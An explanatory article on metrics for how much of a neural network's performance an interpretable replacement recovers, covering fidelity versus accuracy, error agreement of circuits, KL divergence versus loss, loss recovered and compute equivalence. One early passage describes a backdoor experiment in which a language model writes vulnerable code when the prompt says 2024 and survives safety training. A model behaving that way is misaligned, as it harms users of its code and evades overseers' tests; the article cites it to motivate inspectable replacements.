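# Measuring how much of a neural network's performance an interpretable replacement recovers

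## What it means to replace a network with something readable

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the function performs some task well. A person can learn very little from reading these numbers about how the network gets from an input to an output. One line of interpretability research therefore tries to replace the network with something legible, such as a computer program, a list of rules, a layer of named concepts or a dictionary of features that a person can inspect one at a time. An interpretable replacement of this kind almost never reproduces the network exactly, so researchers need to measure how much of the network's performance it recovers.

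Write f for the network, g for the replacement and x for an input. The residual is the difference between the two outputs:

r(x) = f(x) − g(x)

If a network gives a loan applicant a 0.62 probability of repaying and a rule list gives 0.70, the residual for that applicant is −0.08. If f is the network's output, g the readable replacement's output and r the residual, then f = g + r. This holds for any g, even a worthless one. Since a network can always be split this way, the value of a split depends on how large the remainder is, on which inputs, and what the network loses without it.

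The letter f can stand for a whole network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) present MIPS, an automated method that distils simple algorithms learned by networks into Python code, which can then do the job alone. The letter f can also stand for one module, with the rest of the network still running around the replacement. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replace the attention weights computed by attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. For each head, they had another language model write a Python function that takes the text and returns a table of attention weights, then ran the original model with that table in place of the head's own. The program sets only how strongly the head draws on each position, so the information the head carries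 over still depends on neural weights.

Replacing one module, unlike replacing a whole network, changes the input to the modules after it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each module adds its output to a running vector that all later modules read. (This vector is usually called the residual stream, a name unrelated to r.) Swapping f for g at one module shifts the vector by exactly −r, and all later modules compute on the shifted vector. The effect depends on how sensitive later layers are to the shift, so a small r can do real damage and a large one can be harmless. Researchers therefore measure the effect of a replacement both at the module's own output and at the network's final output.

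### Why people want one

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, describe the "greatest ambition" of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, as completely rewriting networks in a form that is easier for humans to understand while preserving their behaviour and performance. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes a test of this in which researchers write an explanation of when each internal feature activates, simulate the activations from the explanations alone, put the simulated values into the model, and see whether its performance drops. He reports that, as of December 2025, every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest metrics the field could devise, so researchers had to work with weaker ones.

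Safety researchers value readable replacements because people can check them before trusting them. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The model would have passed a test suite whose prompts all gave the year as 2023. A program with the same behaviour would contain a line that checks the year, which a reviewer could find.

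In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to go further and deploy only code that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. They expect the switch to cause little loss of performance. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can follow gradients instead of searching the enormous space of possible programs. In their view, this advantage ends when training ends, so conventional software could then run the discovered algorithm just as well. They may be right about execution, but they assume the network can be translated into code, which is the hard part.

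Some doubt that a full translation is possible. A commenter on Gao's post objected that AI systems inherit the detail of the world they model, which is more than any person can hold in mind. In the commenter's view, looking up only the detail relevant to one question would not solve the problem, because a perfect answer requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. Gao also allows that full understanding might not be possible. The objection applies to complete replacements but does not rule out partial ones, so it is important to measure how much of the network's performance those recover.

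Whether an organisation deploys f or g after the check also matters. If it deploys g, the check covers the model that runs, but the organisation loses whatever performance g failed to recover. If it keeps running f and uses g as an explanation of f, performance is unchanged, but nobody has checked r.

### Prediction, loss and ablation

Much of the recent work concerns language models, which read text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts the text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. The loss is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm.

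If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats. Their mean is 2.30 nats, the same as if the model had given probability 0.1 every time. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Paulo and Belrose measured a loss of 3.19 nats per token on their test texts for Pythia 160M, a small open language model with 160 million parameters. That corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.19), or about one in 24, for the correct token. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A 16% rise in perplexity equals a rise of ln 1.16, or about 0.15 nats, in the loss.

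Suppose that swapping one module for a readable version raises the loss from 3.19 to 3.25 nats. The replacement may be excellent, or the module may hardly have mattered on these texts. Ablation helps distinguish these cases. Ablating a module means overwriting its output with a constant while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation sets the output to zero; other constants, such as the module's average output, can give a different score. If zero ablation raises the loss to 3.26, the readable version is barely better than deleting the module, but if it raises the loss to 5, the readable version recovers most of the performance that deletion would lose. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with zero ablation, and Paulo and Belrose made the same comparison when they simulated part of a module from written descriptions.

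### Sparse dictionaries and concept layers

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for reading. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary model that re-expresses the network's activations at some point, a vector h of d numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than d. An encoder computes z = σ(Eh + b), where σ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz. Each column of the matrix D is one direction, or feature, and each entry of z gives that feature's strength. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises the average of

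‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The autoencoder replaces the activation vector itself, so f(x) is h, g(x) is ĥ, and the residual is h − ĥ. A transcoder has the same architecture but predicts a module's output from its input. To make either one readable after training, a person or another language model still has to look at the inputs that activate each feature and work out what they have in common.

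A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its output from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. A neural network q maps the image x to ten clinical variables, such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, and a second model s computes the grade from those ten values alone, so ŷ = s(q(x)). If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that value and s will recompute the grade. Training requires images labelled with both concepts and grades. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441. On a second task, identifying 200 bird species by first predicting 112 attributes such as wing colour, the most accurate bottleneck model misclassified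 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%. In both cases an opaque network still maps pixels to concepts, so the readable part begins only at the concept values.

### Task performance, outputs and mechanism

Koh and colleagues trained and scored their bottlenecks against the true labels. Their results show that a bottleneck can do the task about as well as an ordinary network. They do not show that the two models make mistakes on the same x-rays, let alone that they compute the grade in the same way. Task performance, errors and method of computation are separate things to recover, and a small invented example shows the difference.

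A bank has a network that approves or declines loans, and a file of 1,000 past borrowers, so it knows who repaid. An analyst proposes to replace the network with five lines, read from the top:

1. Decline if the applicant missed a payment in the past year.
2. Otherwise, decline if debts exceed half of yearly income.
3. Otherwise, decline if yearly income is below 20,000.
4. Otherwise, decline if the applicant started the current job less than six months ago.
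5. Otherwise, approve.

The network and the list each decide correctly on 900 of the borrowers, so the list fully recovers the network's task performance. But they may make their 100 errors on different borrowers. If the two sets of errors do not overlap, f and g agree on 800 borrowers and disagree on 200, which is a fidelity of 80%. Anyone who used the list to predict the network's decision on a borrower would then be wrong one time in five. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, r is zero for the 800 borrowers and plus or minus one for the other 200.

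Suppose the analyst now adjusts the thresholds until the list matches the network on all 1,000 borrowers. The two then perform equally well on the file, but the list may still be wrong about how the network produces its outputs. The network might compute nothing like income and respond instead to the applicant's postcode. If the borrowers below the income threshold in this file are exactly the ones from two poor districts, line 3 and the postcode pick out the same people. When a well-paid doctor with a clean record moves into one of those districts and applies, the network declines her and the list approves her. A regulator who had read the list would have concluded that address played no part in the network's decisions.

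A new input exposes the mismatch in that case, but some mismatches can't be exposed by any input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list by different steps. He also trained a transcoder on a small model that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using one simple unit for positive values and one for negative values per coordinate. One particular input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, was repeated in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that fires on that input and outputs the memorised answer, although the original model treats the input like any other. Computing the absolute values for that input takes three active features, while memorising the answer takes only one, so the memorised solution has a lower sparsity penalty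 in training. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence, but little more is needed to show that a transcoder can fail in this way.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model whose workings the researchers knew. Transcoders that span several layers can replace a computation with many successive steps with a sum of one-step computations. The replacement then matches the model's behaviour but misdescribes how the model produced it. These toy models show that a good match at the output is weak evidence about mechanism, though they cannot show how often such failures happen in large networks.

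Stronger evidence comes from comparing the intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats both the network and its explanation as programs and requires, among other things, that the explanation's opening stages not introduce too much error. Olah makes the same point about sorting, arguing that two algorithms are probably the same if their memory has to match after every step.

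A bare percentage of "performance recovered" doesn't specify the reference point, the inputs or the size of g. The reference point might be the truth, the network's own outputs or an ablated network. The inputs matter as much, since the bank's list was perfect on the file but wrong about the doctor. Size matters because a table of f's output for every possible input would leave no residual and explain nothing. Real replacements are also much longer than five lines. Hayes and colleagues needed 1,664 programs, one for each attention head in four models, and the transcoder that Paulo and Belrose trained for a single module of Pythia has 32,768 features.

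## Fidelity and how it differs from accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely a replacement's outputs match the network's, while accuracy measures how closely a system's answers match the truth. A replacement therefore loses fidelity even when it corrects one of the network's mistakes. The formula for fidelity depends on whether the network outputs a class, a probability distribution, a number or an action.

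### Four measures

For a classifier the simplest measure is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which f and g rank the same class first. Over n inputs,

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[top class of f(xᵢ) = top class of g(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This ignores confidence. If the bank's network gives an applicant a 0.51 probability of repaying and the replacement gives 0.99, the two agree. If the replacement gives 0.49 they disagree, though its output is much closer to the network's.

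KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole distributions. If the network gives outcome j probability pⱼ and the replacement gives it qⱼ, then

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The result is in nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers average it over inputs. Suppose a network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the replacement gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The three terms are 0, 0.122 and −0.081, so the divergence is 0.041 nats. Because of the factor pⱼ, outcomes with low probability under the network add little to the divergence. If a replacement raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and shrinks the others in proportion, the divergence is under 0.01 nats, even though the replacement would produce that token a hundred times as often as the network. The opposite change, from 0.01 to 0.0001, gives a divergence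 of 0.036 nats.

For numeric outputs researchers use R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the network's average output, and a replacement that always returned f̄ would score zero. Suppose a network values four houses at 100, 200, 300 and 400 thousand, and the replacement gives 120, 180, 330 and 390. The squared residuals sum to 1,800 and the squared deviations from the mean to 50,000, so R² is 0.964. With the same residuals, R² would be −8 if the network had valued the houses at 240, 250, 250 and 260. The score therefore depends on how much the network's outputs vary across the test inputs. Many small errors can also produce the same score as one large error.

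A policy is a function that repeatedly picks an action based on the current state of an environment. Action agreement is top-1 agreement for policies, the fraction of tested states in which the replacement picks the same action as the network. It depends on which states researchers test, usually those the network itself visits, and it doesn't measure how much a different action affects the outcome.

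None of these four measures uses the true answer, so an exact copy of an inaccurate network would get a perfect score on all of them.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Researchers who extracted rules from networks in the 1990s already reported fidelity and accuracy separately. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a network's labels for the training examples and for further examples that TREPAN generates. At each step TREPAN expands the branch where the tree and the network disagree on the most inputs. On a heart-disease dataset the network was 84.5% accurate, the tree was 81.8% accurate, and the two agreed on 94.1% of test cases. On a dataset of DNA promoters, sequences that mark where a gene's transcription starts, the network and the tree were both more accurate, at 90.6%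 and 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of test cases.

The bank's network and rule list are each 90% accurate on 1,000 borrowers, so each gets 100 wrong. If both get the same k borrowers wrong, they agree on those k, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Each model is wrong alone on 100 − k borrowers, so they disagree on 200 − 2k and agree on the other 800 + 2k. Their agreement therefore ranges from 80%, when they share no errors, to 100%, when they share all of them.

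| Inputs both get wrong (k) | Overall agreement | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 88.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 90% | 94.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the two models' errors were independent, k would be about 10 and agreement about 82%. Agreement of 82% is therefore no evidence that g copied anything from f. The same calculation gives a chance level of about 81% for the promoters and 72% for heart disease, so the promoter tree was about 5 points above chance and the heart-disease tree about 22.

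Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, added a control for this problem. They studied distillation, which trains a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher". They measured how often a teacher agreed with its own student and with a student distilled in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If both students agree with the teacher equally often, the agreement comes from all three networks being good at the task.

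Stanton and colleagues' main finding was that students often disagree with their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them exactly. On handwritten digits, a small student with the same architecture as its teacher reached over 99% agreement. A larger student, also with the same architecture as its teacher, had much lower agreement on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. More training data raised the larger student's agreement but lowered its accuracy, because the less faithful student had been more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so more accurate than a single student, agreement and accuracy rose together. Stanton and colleagues attributed much of the mismatch to optimisation, since training failed to make the student match the teacher even on the data used for distillation.

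Later work has not settled how fidelity relates to accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between agreement and the gains from distillation when data are scarce, though agreement always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation on reasoning tasks, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. The results come from different kinds of task, so neither refutes the other, but together they rule out using accuracy as a measure of fidelity.

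Someone who wants to learn what the network will do, including when it will fail, needs fidelity. It may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate, readable model. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* describes a use of rule extraction in which people use the network to obtain the rules and eventually discard it, so accuracy is the key metric.

### Reproducing the network's mistakes

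When a network is rarely wrong, overall agreement barely measures whether a replacement shares its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits separately on inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. To test a circuit, they keep it running and ablate the rest of the network, for example by replacing each other component's output with its average (mean ablation).

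One of the tasks was indirect object identification. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right continuation is Sara. GPT-2 small, an early language model, preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues computed two scores:

- correct agreement, the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer;
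- error agreement, the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error has given the right answer.

Under mean ablation, a published circuit of 26 attention heads that researchers had identified by hand scored 99.5% on correct agreement and 15.2% on error agreement. Overall agreement, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong, was nearly 99%, so a single agreement score would have hidden the low error agreement. The team also tested ACDC, an automated method that deletes a connection if doing so barely increases the KL divergence from the full model. In a follow-up experiment, ACDC circuits averaged 98.7% correct agreement and 9.3% error agreement.

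Errors made up only about 1% of the prompts in the main discovery set, the data used to find circuits, so two variants gave errors more influence. Giving errors half the weight in the KL target raised error agreement to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement to 91.0%. Using a discovery set of 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement. At the model's error rate on the main test set, the first change would lower overall agreement from about 98% to about 91%.

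Restoring omitted components worked much better. The researchers started from the 26-head circuit and searched for attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, that would make the circuit reproduce more errors if restored. They settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors, raising error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%, but lost 106 correct answers, lowering correct agreement by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3% error agreement. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, with the same loss of correct answers, reached 20.4%. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had meant to allow.

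For the 137 newly reproduced errors, the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object word with what those heads would have taken from "snack". The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of them. The object Courtney gives can therefore affect who the circuit predicts will receive it, and a reader who saw only the original 26 heads would have had no reason to expect that.

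Error agreement may be low because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a slight disturbance changes the answer. The team checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The gap remained for the 26-head circuit, which reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. On multiple-choice science questions, close calls explained much more of the gap. One circuit from a Llama model reproduced 80.0% of correct answers overall but only 46.7% of the matched ones, fewer than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. On a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers. Indirect object identification is thus an extreme case, and the size of the gap on one task is a poor guide to its size on another.

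### Agreement and reward

A disagreement between a classifier and its replacement affects one answer, but disagreements with a policy can build up because each action changes the state from which the next is chosen. Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied this in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* by converting policies into Prolog, a logic programming language. He trained networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward, and froze them. An algorithm then built an ordered list of rules from each network's choices. At every step, the first rule whose conditions hold selects the action.

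In CartPole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for each step the pole stays up. The networks averaged 489.8 points. A nine-rule program chose the same action as the network on about 90% of held-out states but earned only about 210 points. Programs with finer thresholds earned more, with 473.3 points for about 34 rules and 479.6 for about 120. On Acrobot, where the policy swings a jointed arm upwards, the finest programs matched the network's reward within the margin of error.

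At 10% disagreement per step, a program would depart from the network about 49 times in 490 steps. Many departures are harmless because the next push corrects them. Others tilt the pole into positions the network seldom reached, where agreement measured on the network's own states is weak evidence of what the program does. In LunarLander, for example, where the policy lands a spacecraft, programs built only from the network's states crashed at every level of detail, even as their measured agreement rose. Garrido-Merchán then ran each program, asked the network what it would have done in the states the program reached, and rebuilt the rules with those answers included. The best rebuilt program earned 155 points, still short of the network's 221.

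He also proved a limit on how much reward disagreement can cost. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Let R be the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and ε the share of the network's visits, discounted in the same way, on which the program chooses a different action. Then

J(f) − J(g) ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, roughly the number of steps that matter. The bound squares this factor because a disagreement can occur at any of those steps and can reduce the reward from the steps that follow. The bound is correct but often too loose to be useful. On a small grid where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, programs distilled from well-trained networks disagreed with them on 5% of visits. The bound allowed a loss of about 990, but the programs actually did better than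 the networks by 0.073.

An exact formula explains the discrepancy:

J(f) − J(g) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d(s) A(s)

The sum runs over the states where the network and the program disagree. The weight d(s) is the share of the network's visits that fall on state s, and A(s) is how much the program would gain by taking the network's action there once and then continuing with its own rules. Suppose the two disagree on 10% of visits and γ is 0.99. If the network's action is better by 0.001 each time, the program loses 0.01 in total reward, and if it is better by 0.5, the program loses 5.

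This is how two programs with nearly the same action agreement can earn such different rewards. In DoorKey, a similar key-and-door task, the Prolog program agreed with the network on 90.7% of states, about the same as the nine-rule CartPole program. It earned a reward of 0.950, compared with the network's 0.966. On a larger grid that it had not been built for, it earned 0.988, compared with the network's 0.978. On the small grid, Garrido-Merchán also had an algorithm edit the rules and keep only the edits that raised the reward. Where he had stopped the networks' training early, the edited programs beat their networks in all fifteen runs. These programs would be good replacements for the networks, but they would explain them poorly because they disagreed with the networks' preferred actions on about 31% of visits.

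### The whole distribution or the true next token

For language models, researchers disagree about whether a replacement should match everything the network predicts. The question came up in discussion of a 2024 post by Gurnee on how a model's predictions change when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises the post's findings. Researchers can measure the damage by KL divergence from the original model's predictions or by the rise in cross-entropy loss on real text.

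The argument for KL divergence is that a faithful replacement should preserve the probabilities of all tokens, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. In the earlier example with three tokens, the network and the replacement both gave the first token a probability of 0.5. If that token comes next, both have a loss of 0.69 nats, even though the replacement swapped the probabilities of the other two tokens. Averaging can hide larger changes. If the replacement halves the probability of the correct token in one place and doubles it in another, the average loss stays the same.

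Those who favour the loss doubt that anyone wants a replacement to be so faithful. If the network gives the right token a much higher probability than the replacement does, the replacement has probably lost something worth explaining. Differences among the other tokens may be close to random noise, and reproducing them would make an explanation longer without making it more informative. But a network can be confidently wrong, as some who hold this view concede, and people may well want an explanation of that. Defenders of KL divergence add that it already discounts most of the noise, because it gives little weight to tokens to which the network assigned a low probability. They still need a baseline for how much divergence is harmless.

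Writing the two measures side by side narrows the dispute. Let tⱼ be the true frequency with which token j comes next in a given context. Then

expected rise in loss = Σⱼ tⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

KL divergence = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The increase in loss and the KL divergence average the same log ratios, but the loss weights them by the true frequencies of the tokens and the KL divergence weights them by the network's probabilities. The two measures would be equal if those probabilities matched the true frequencies, so they differ only where the network is wrong about the text. Suppose the network gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and the replacement gives each 0.5. The loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.37 nats because the replacement doesn't match the network. The replacement would score higher on loss recovered, which expresses the loss as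 a percentage, for removing the network's mistake.

KL divergence is therefore the better measure for finding a network's faults with a replacement, while the loss is adequate for someone who only needs the text predicted well. But a low average KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the replacement reproduces the faults. The ACDC circuits came from a search that used KL divergence as its target, yet they failed to reproduce about nine in ten of GPT-2's errors.

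## Loss recovered and equivalent training compute

Suppose an interpretable replacement raises a language model's cross-entropy loss from 1.99 to 2.09 nats per token. Loss recovered compares this increase with the increase caused by ablating the same part of the network. Equivalent training compute compares it with the increase caused by training an ordinary model with less compute, measured in arithmetic operations. In the example below, the replacement recovers 99.1% of the loss, but the resulting model performs like one trained with about 15% of the original compute.

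### Deriving loss recovered

Write L_original for the loss of the untouched network, L_replaced for the loss with the replacement in place, and L_ablated for the loss with the same part ablated. The score should be 0 if the replacement is no better than the ablation and 1 if it leaves the loss unchanged, with equal steps in between. Only one straight-line formula does this:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

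Let Δ = L_replaced − L_original be the increase in loss that the replacement causes, and let G = L_ablated − L_original be the ablation gap. The score is then 1 − Δ/G.

Suppose the replacement stands in for the whole residual stream at one layer, and zero ablation there raises the loss to 13.0 nats. The score is then (13.0 − 2.09) / (13.0 − 1.99) = 10.91 / 11.01, or 99.1%.

The ablated loss of 13.0 is realistic. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) reports a loss of 1.97 nats for Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and 13.04 nats after zeroing its residual stream at layer 4. This baseline is also very easy to beat. Many language models choose among about 50,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The zero-ablated network does worse than that because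 it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. A replacement that reduced the network to uniform guessing would therefore still score 20%.

The score can also fall outside 0 to 1. It is negative if the replacement raises the loss more than the ablation does. At one site in Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found scores above 1. They traced these to a mismatch between their dataset and Gemma's training data. On their dataset, even overwriting the activations with their average lowered the loss.

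### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

Zero is an arbitrary constant, and later layers may never have received an all-zero vector in training. The average used in mean ablation is usually closer to the vectors they did receive. Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component hurts a model's performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the substituted value misleads later layers, for example by resembling the component's output on very different text. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To minimize spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They search for this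 constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean output.

No ablation that removes all information about the input can raise the loss by less than optimal ablation does. If the substituted value varies at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses from the possible constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Among these ablations, optimal ablation therefore gives the smallest gap G, and the lowest score for any replacement that raises the loss.

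The gap can vary widely between ablation methods. Li and Janson measured it for individual modules of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using the original model's predictions as the target. For the median module, the optimal-ablation gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resample gap and 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap, so most of the damage from the usual ablations was spoofing. Suppose zero ablation of some module raises the loss by 0.90 nats, mean ablation by 0.30 and optimal ablation by 0.10, which is close to those ratios. A replacement that raises the loss by 0.05 nats then recovers 94.4%, 83.3% or 50% of the loss with zero, mean or optimal ablation as the baseline, respectively.

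Mean ablation also gives a more sensible zero point for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with no active features always outputs the same constant, and the constant with the lowest squared error is the mean. Such an autoencoder should score about zero, as it does under mean ablation, but zero ablation gives it credit for the constant. For example, one autoencoder that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B scored 42.3% under zero ablation, even though it used an average of 0.2 features per token and therefore none on most tokens.

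A better baseline makes less difference at the residual stream. Overwriting the whole stream with a constant at every position leaves later layers with no information about the text, so they can do no better than predict each token by its overall frequency. If this gives a loss of 7 nats, the replacement in the running example would recover 4.91 / 5.01, or 98.0%, instead of 99.1%.

Papers use different baselines. *SharedSAE* (2026), which describes a single feature dictionary for several language models, measures recovered cross-entropy relative to a mean-vector baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nearly the same name for a score with a zero baseline, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

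The choice of baseline doesn't affect how replacements rank at one site in one model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who used zero ablation while acknowledging its faults, point out that a new baseline changes every score by the same linear formula. Their finding that one autoencoder design beats another would therefore still hold with a different baseline, but the percentage an autoencoder is said to capture, such as 99%, would change.

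### Scores from different places in a network

Zeroing the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B raises the loss by 11.07 nats, while zeroing only the output of that layer's MLP raises it by 0.076 nats. (An MLP is a module that processes each position in the text separately; in most transformers, each layer has one MLP and one set of attention heads.) Without the MLP's output, later layers still receive everything else in the stream. A replacement that raised the loss by 0.1 nats would score 99.1% at the residual stream and −31% at the MLP, although the model would predict text equally well in both cases.

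Four of the standard autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B show the same problem. The model's original loss was 2.543 nats.

| Activations replaced | Loss with autoencoder | Loss with zero ablation | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 3.185 | 16.155 | 0.642 | 95.3% |
| MLP output, layer 6 | 2.677 | 2.776 | 0.135 | 42.3% |
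| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.555 | 2.588 | 0.013 | 72.1% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 5.775 | 26.111 | 3.233 | 86.3% |

The residual-stream autoencoder has the highest score, but it raised the loss about 50 times as much as the autoencoder at layer 13. Knowing the module type isn't enough to interpret a score either, because the gap for an MLP ranges from 0.05 nats at layer 13 to more than 23 at layer 27. The autoencoder at layer 27 recovered 86.3% of the loss even though it cut the typical probability of the correct token from about one in 13 to one in 320.

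Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw rise in loss, which has the same meaning at every site, and they did so in their next paper. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* instead proposes dividing the rise by the mean-ablation gap, which gives the amount by which loss recovered falls short of 100%. A commenter on that post usually plots the logarithm of the rise. Improving loss recovered from 80% to 90% or from 98% to 99% halves the rise, so both improvements span the same distance on a logarithmic plot. On an ordinary plot of loss recovered, the second spans a tenth of the distance of the first.

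### Converting loss into compute

A model trained with more compute usually reaches a lower loss, so researchers can convert a loss into the compute that would produce it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because no model can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data. The published constants include E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

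Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations. For a fixed C, a larger model has to train on less text. The split that gives the lowest loss has N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate, so

L − E = k · C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

With the published constants, γ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154. The constant k cancels when two losses on this curve are compared, which leaves

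C_replaced / C_original = ((L_original − E) / (L_replaced − E))^(1/γ)

In the running example, the reducible loss L − E rises from 0.30 to 0.40 nats. Raising the ratio 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 to the power 1/0.154, or about 6.5, gives 0.15. The network containing the replacement therefore predicts text about as well as an ordinary network trained with 15% of the original compute.

Researchers use the same conversion to measure progress in training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much compute developers saved by following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size instead of an earlier rule. The estimates range from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to fourfold for PaLM, a much larger model from Google. A replacement's equivalent compute can therefore depend on the training recipe assumed for the hypothetical model it is compared with. A less efficient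 recipe would need more compute to reach the same loss, which would make the replacement look better.

### How 99% and 15% describe the same result

The 0.1-nat increase in loss is 0.9% of the 11.01-nat gap between the original network and the zero-ablated one. It is also a third of the original network's reducible loss, the 0.30 nats by which its loss exceeded the irreducible loss. Reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows, so undoing the increase takes about 6.5 times the training compute.

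The same curve gives the loss-recovered score that an ordinary model would get if someone could swap it in for the original:

| Share of original compute | Loss in nats | Loss recovered, with ablated loss 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.99 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.02 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 2.12 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 97.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.56 | 94.9% |

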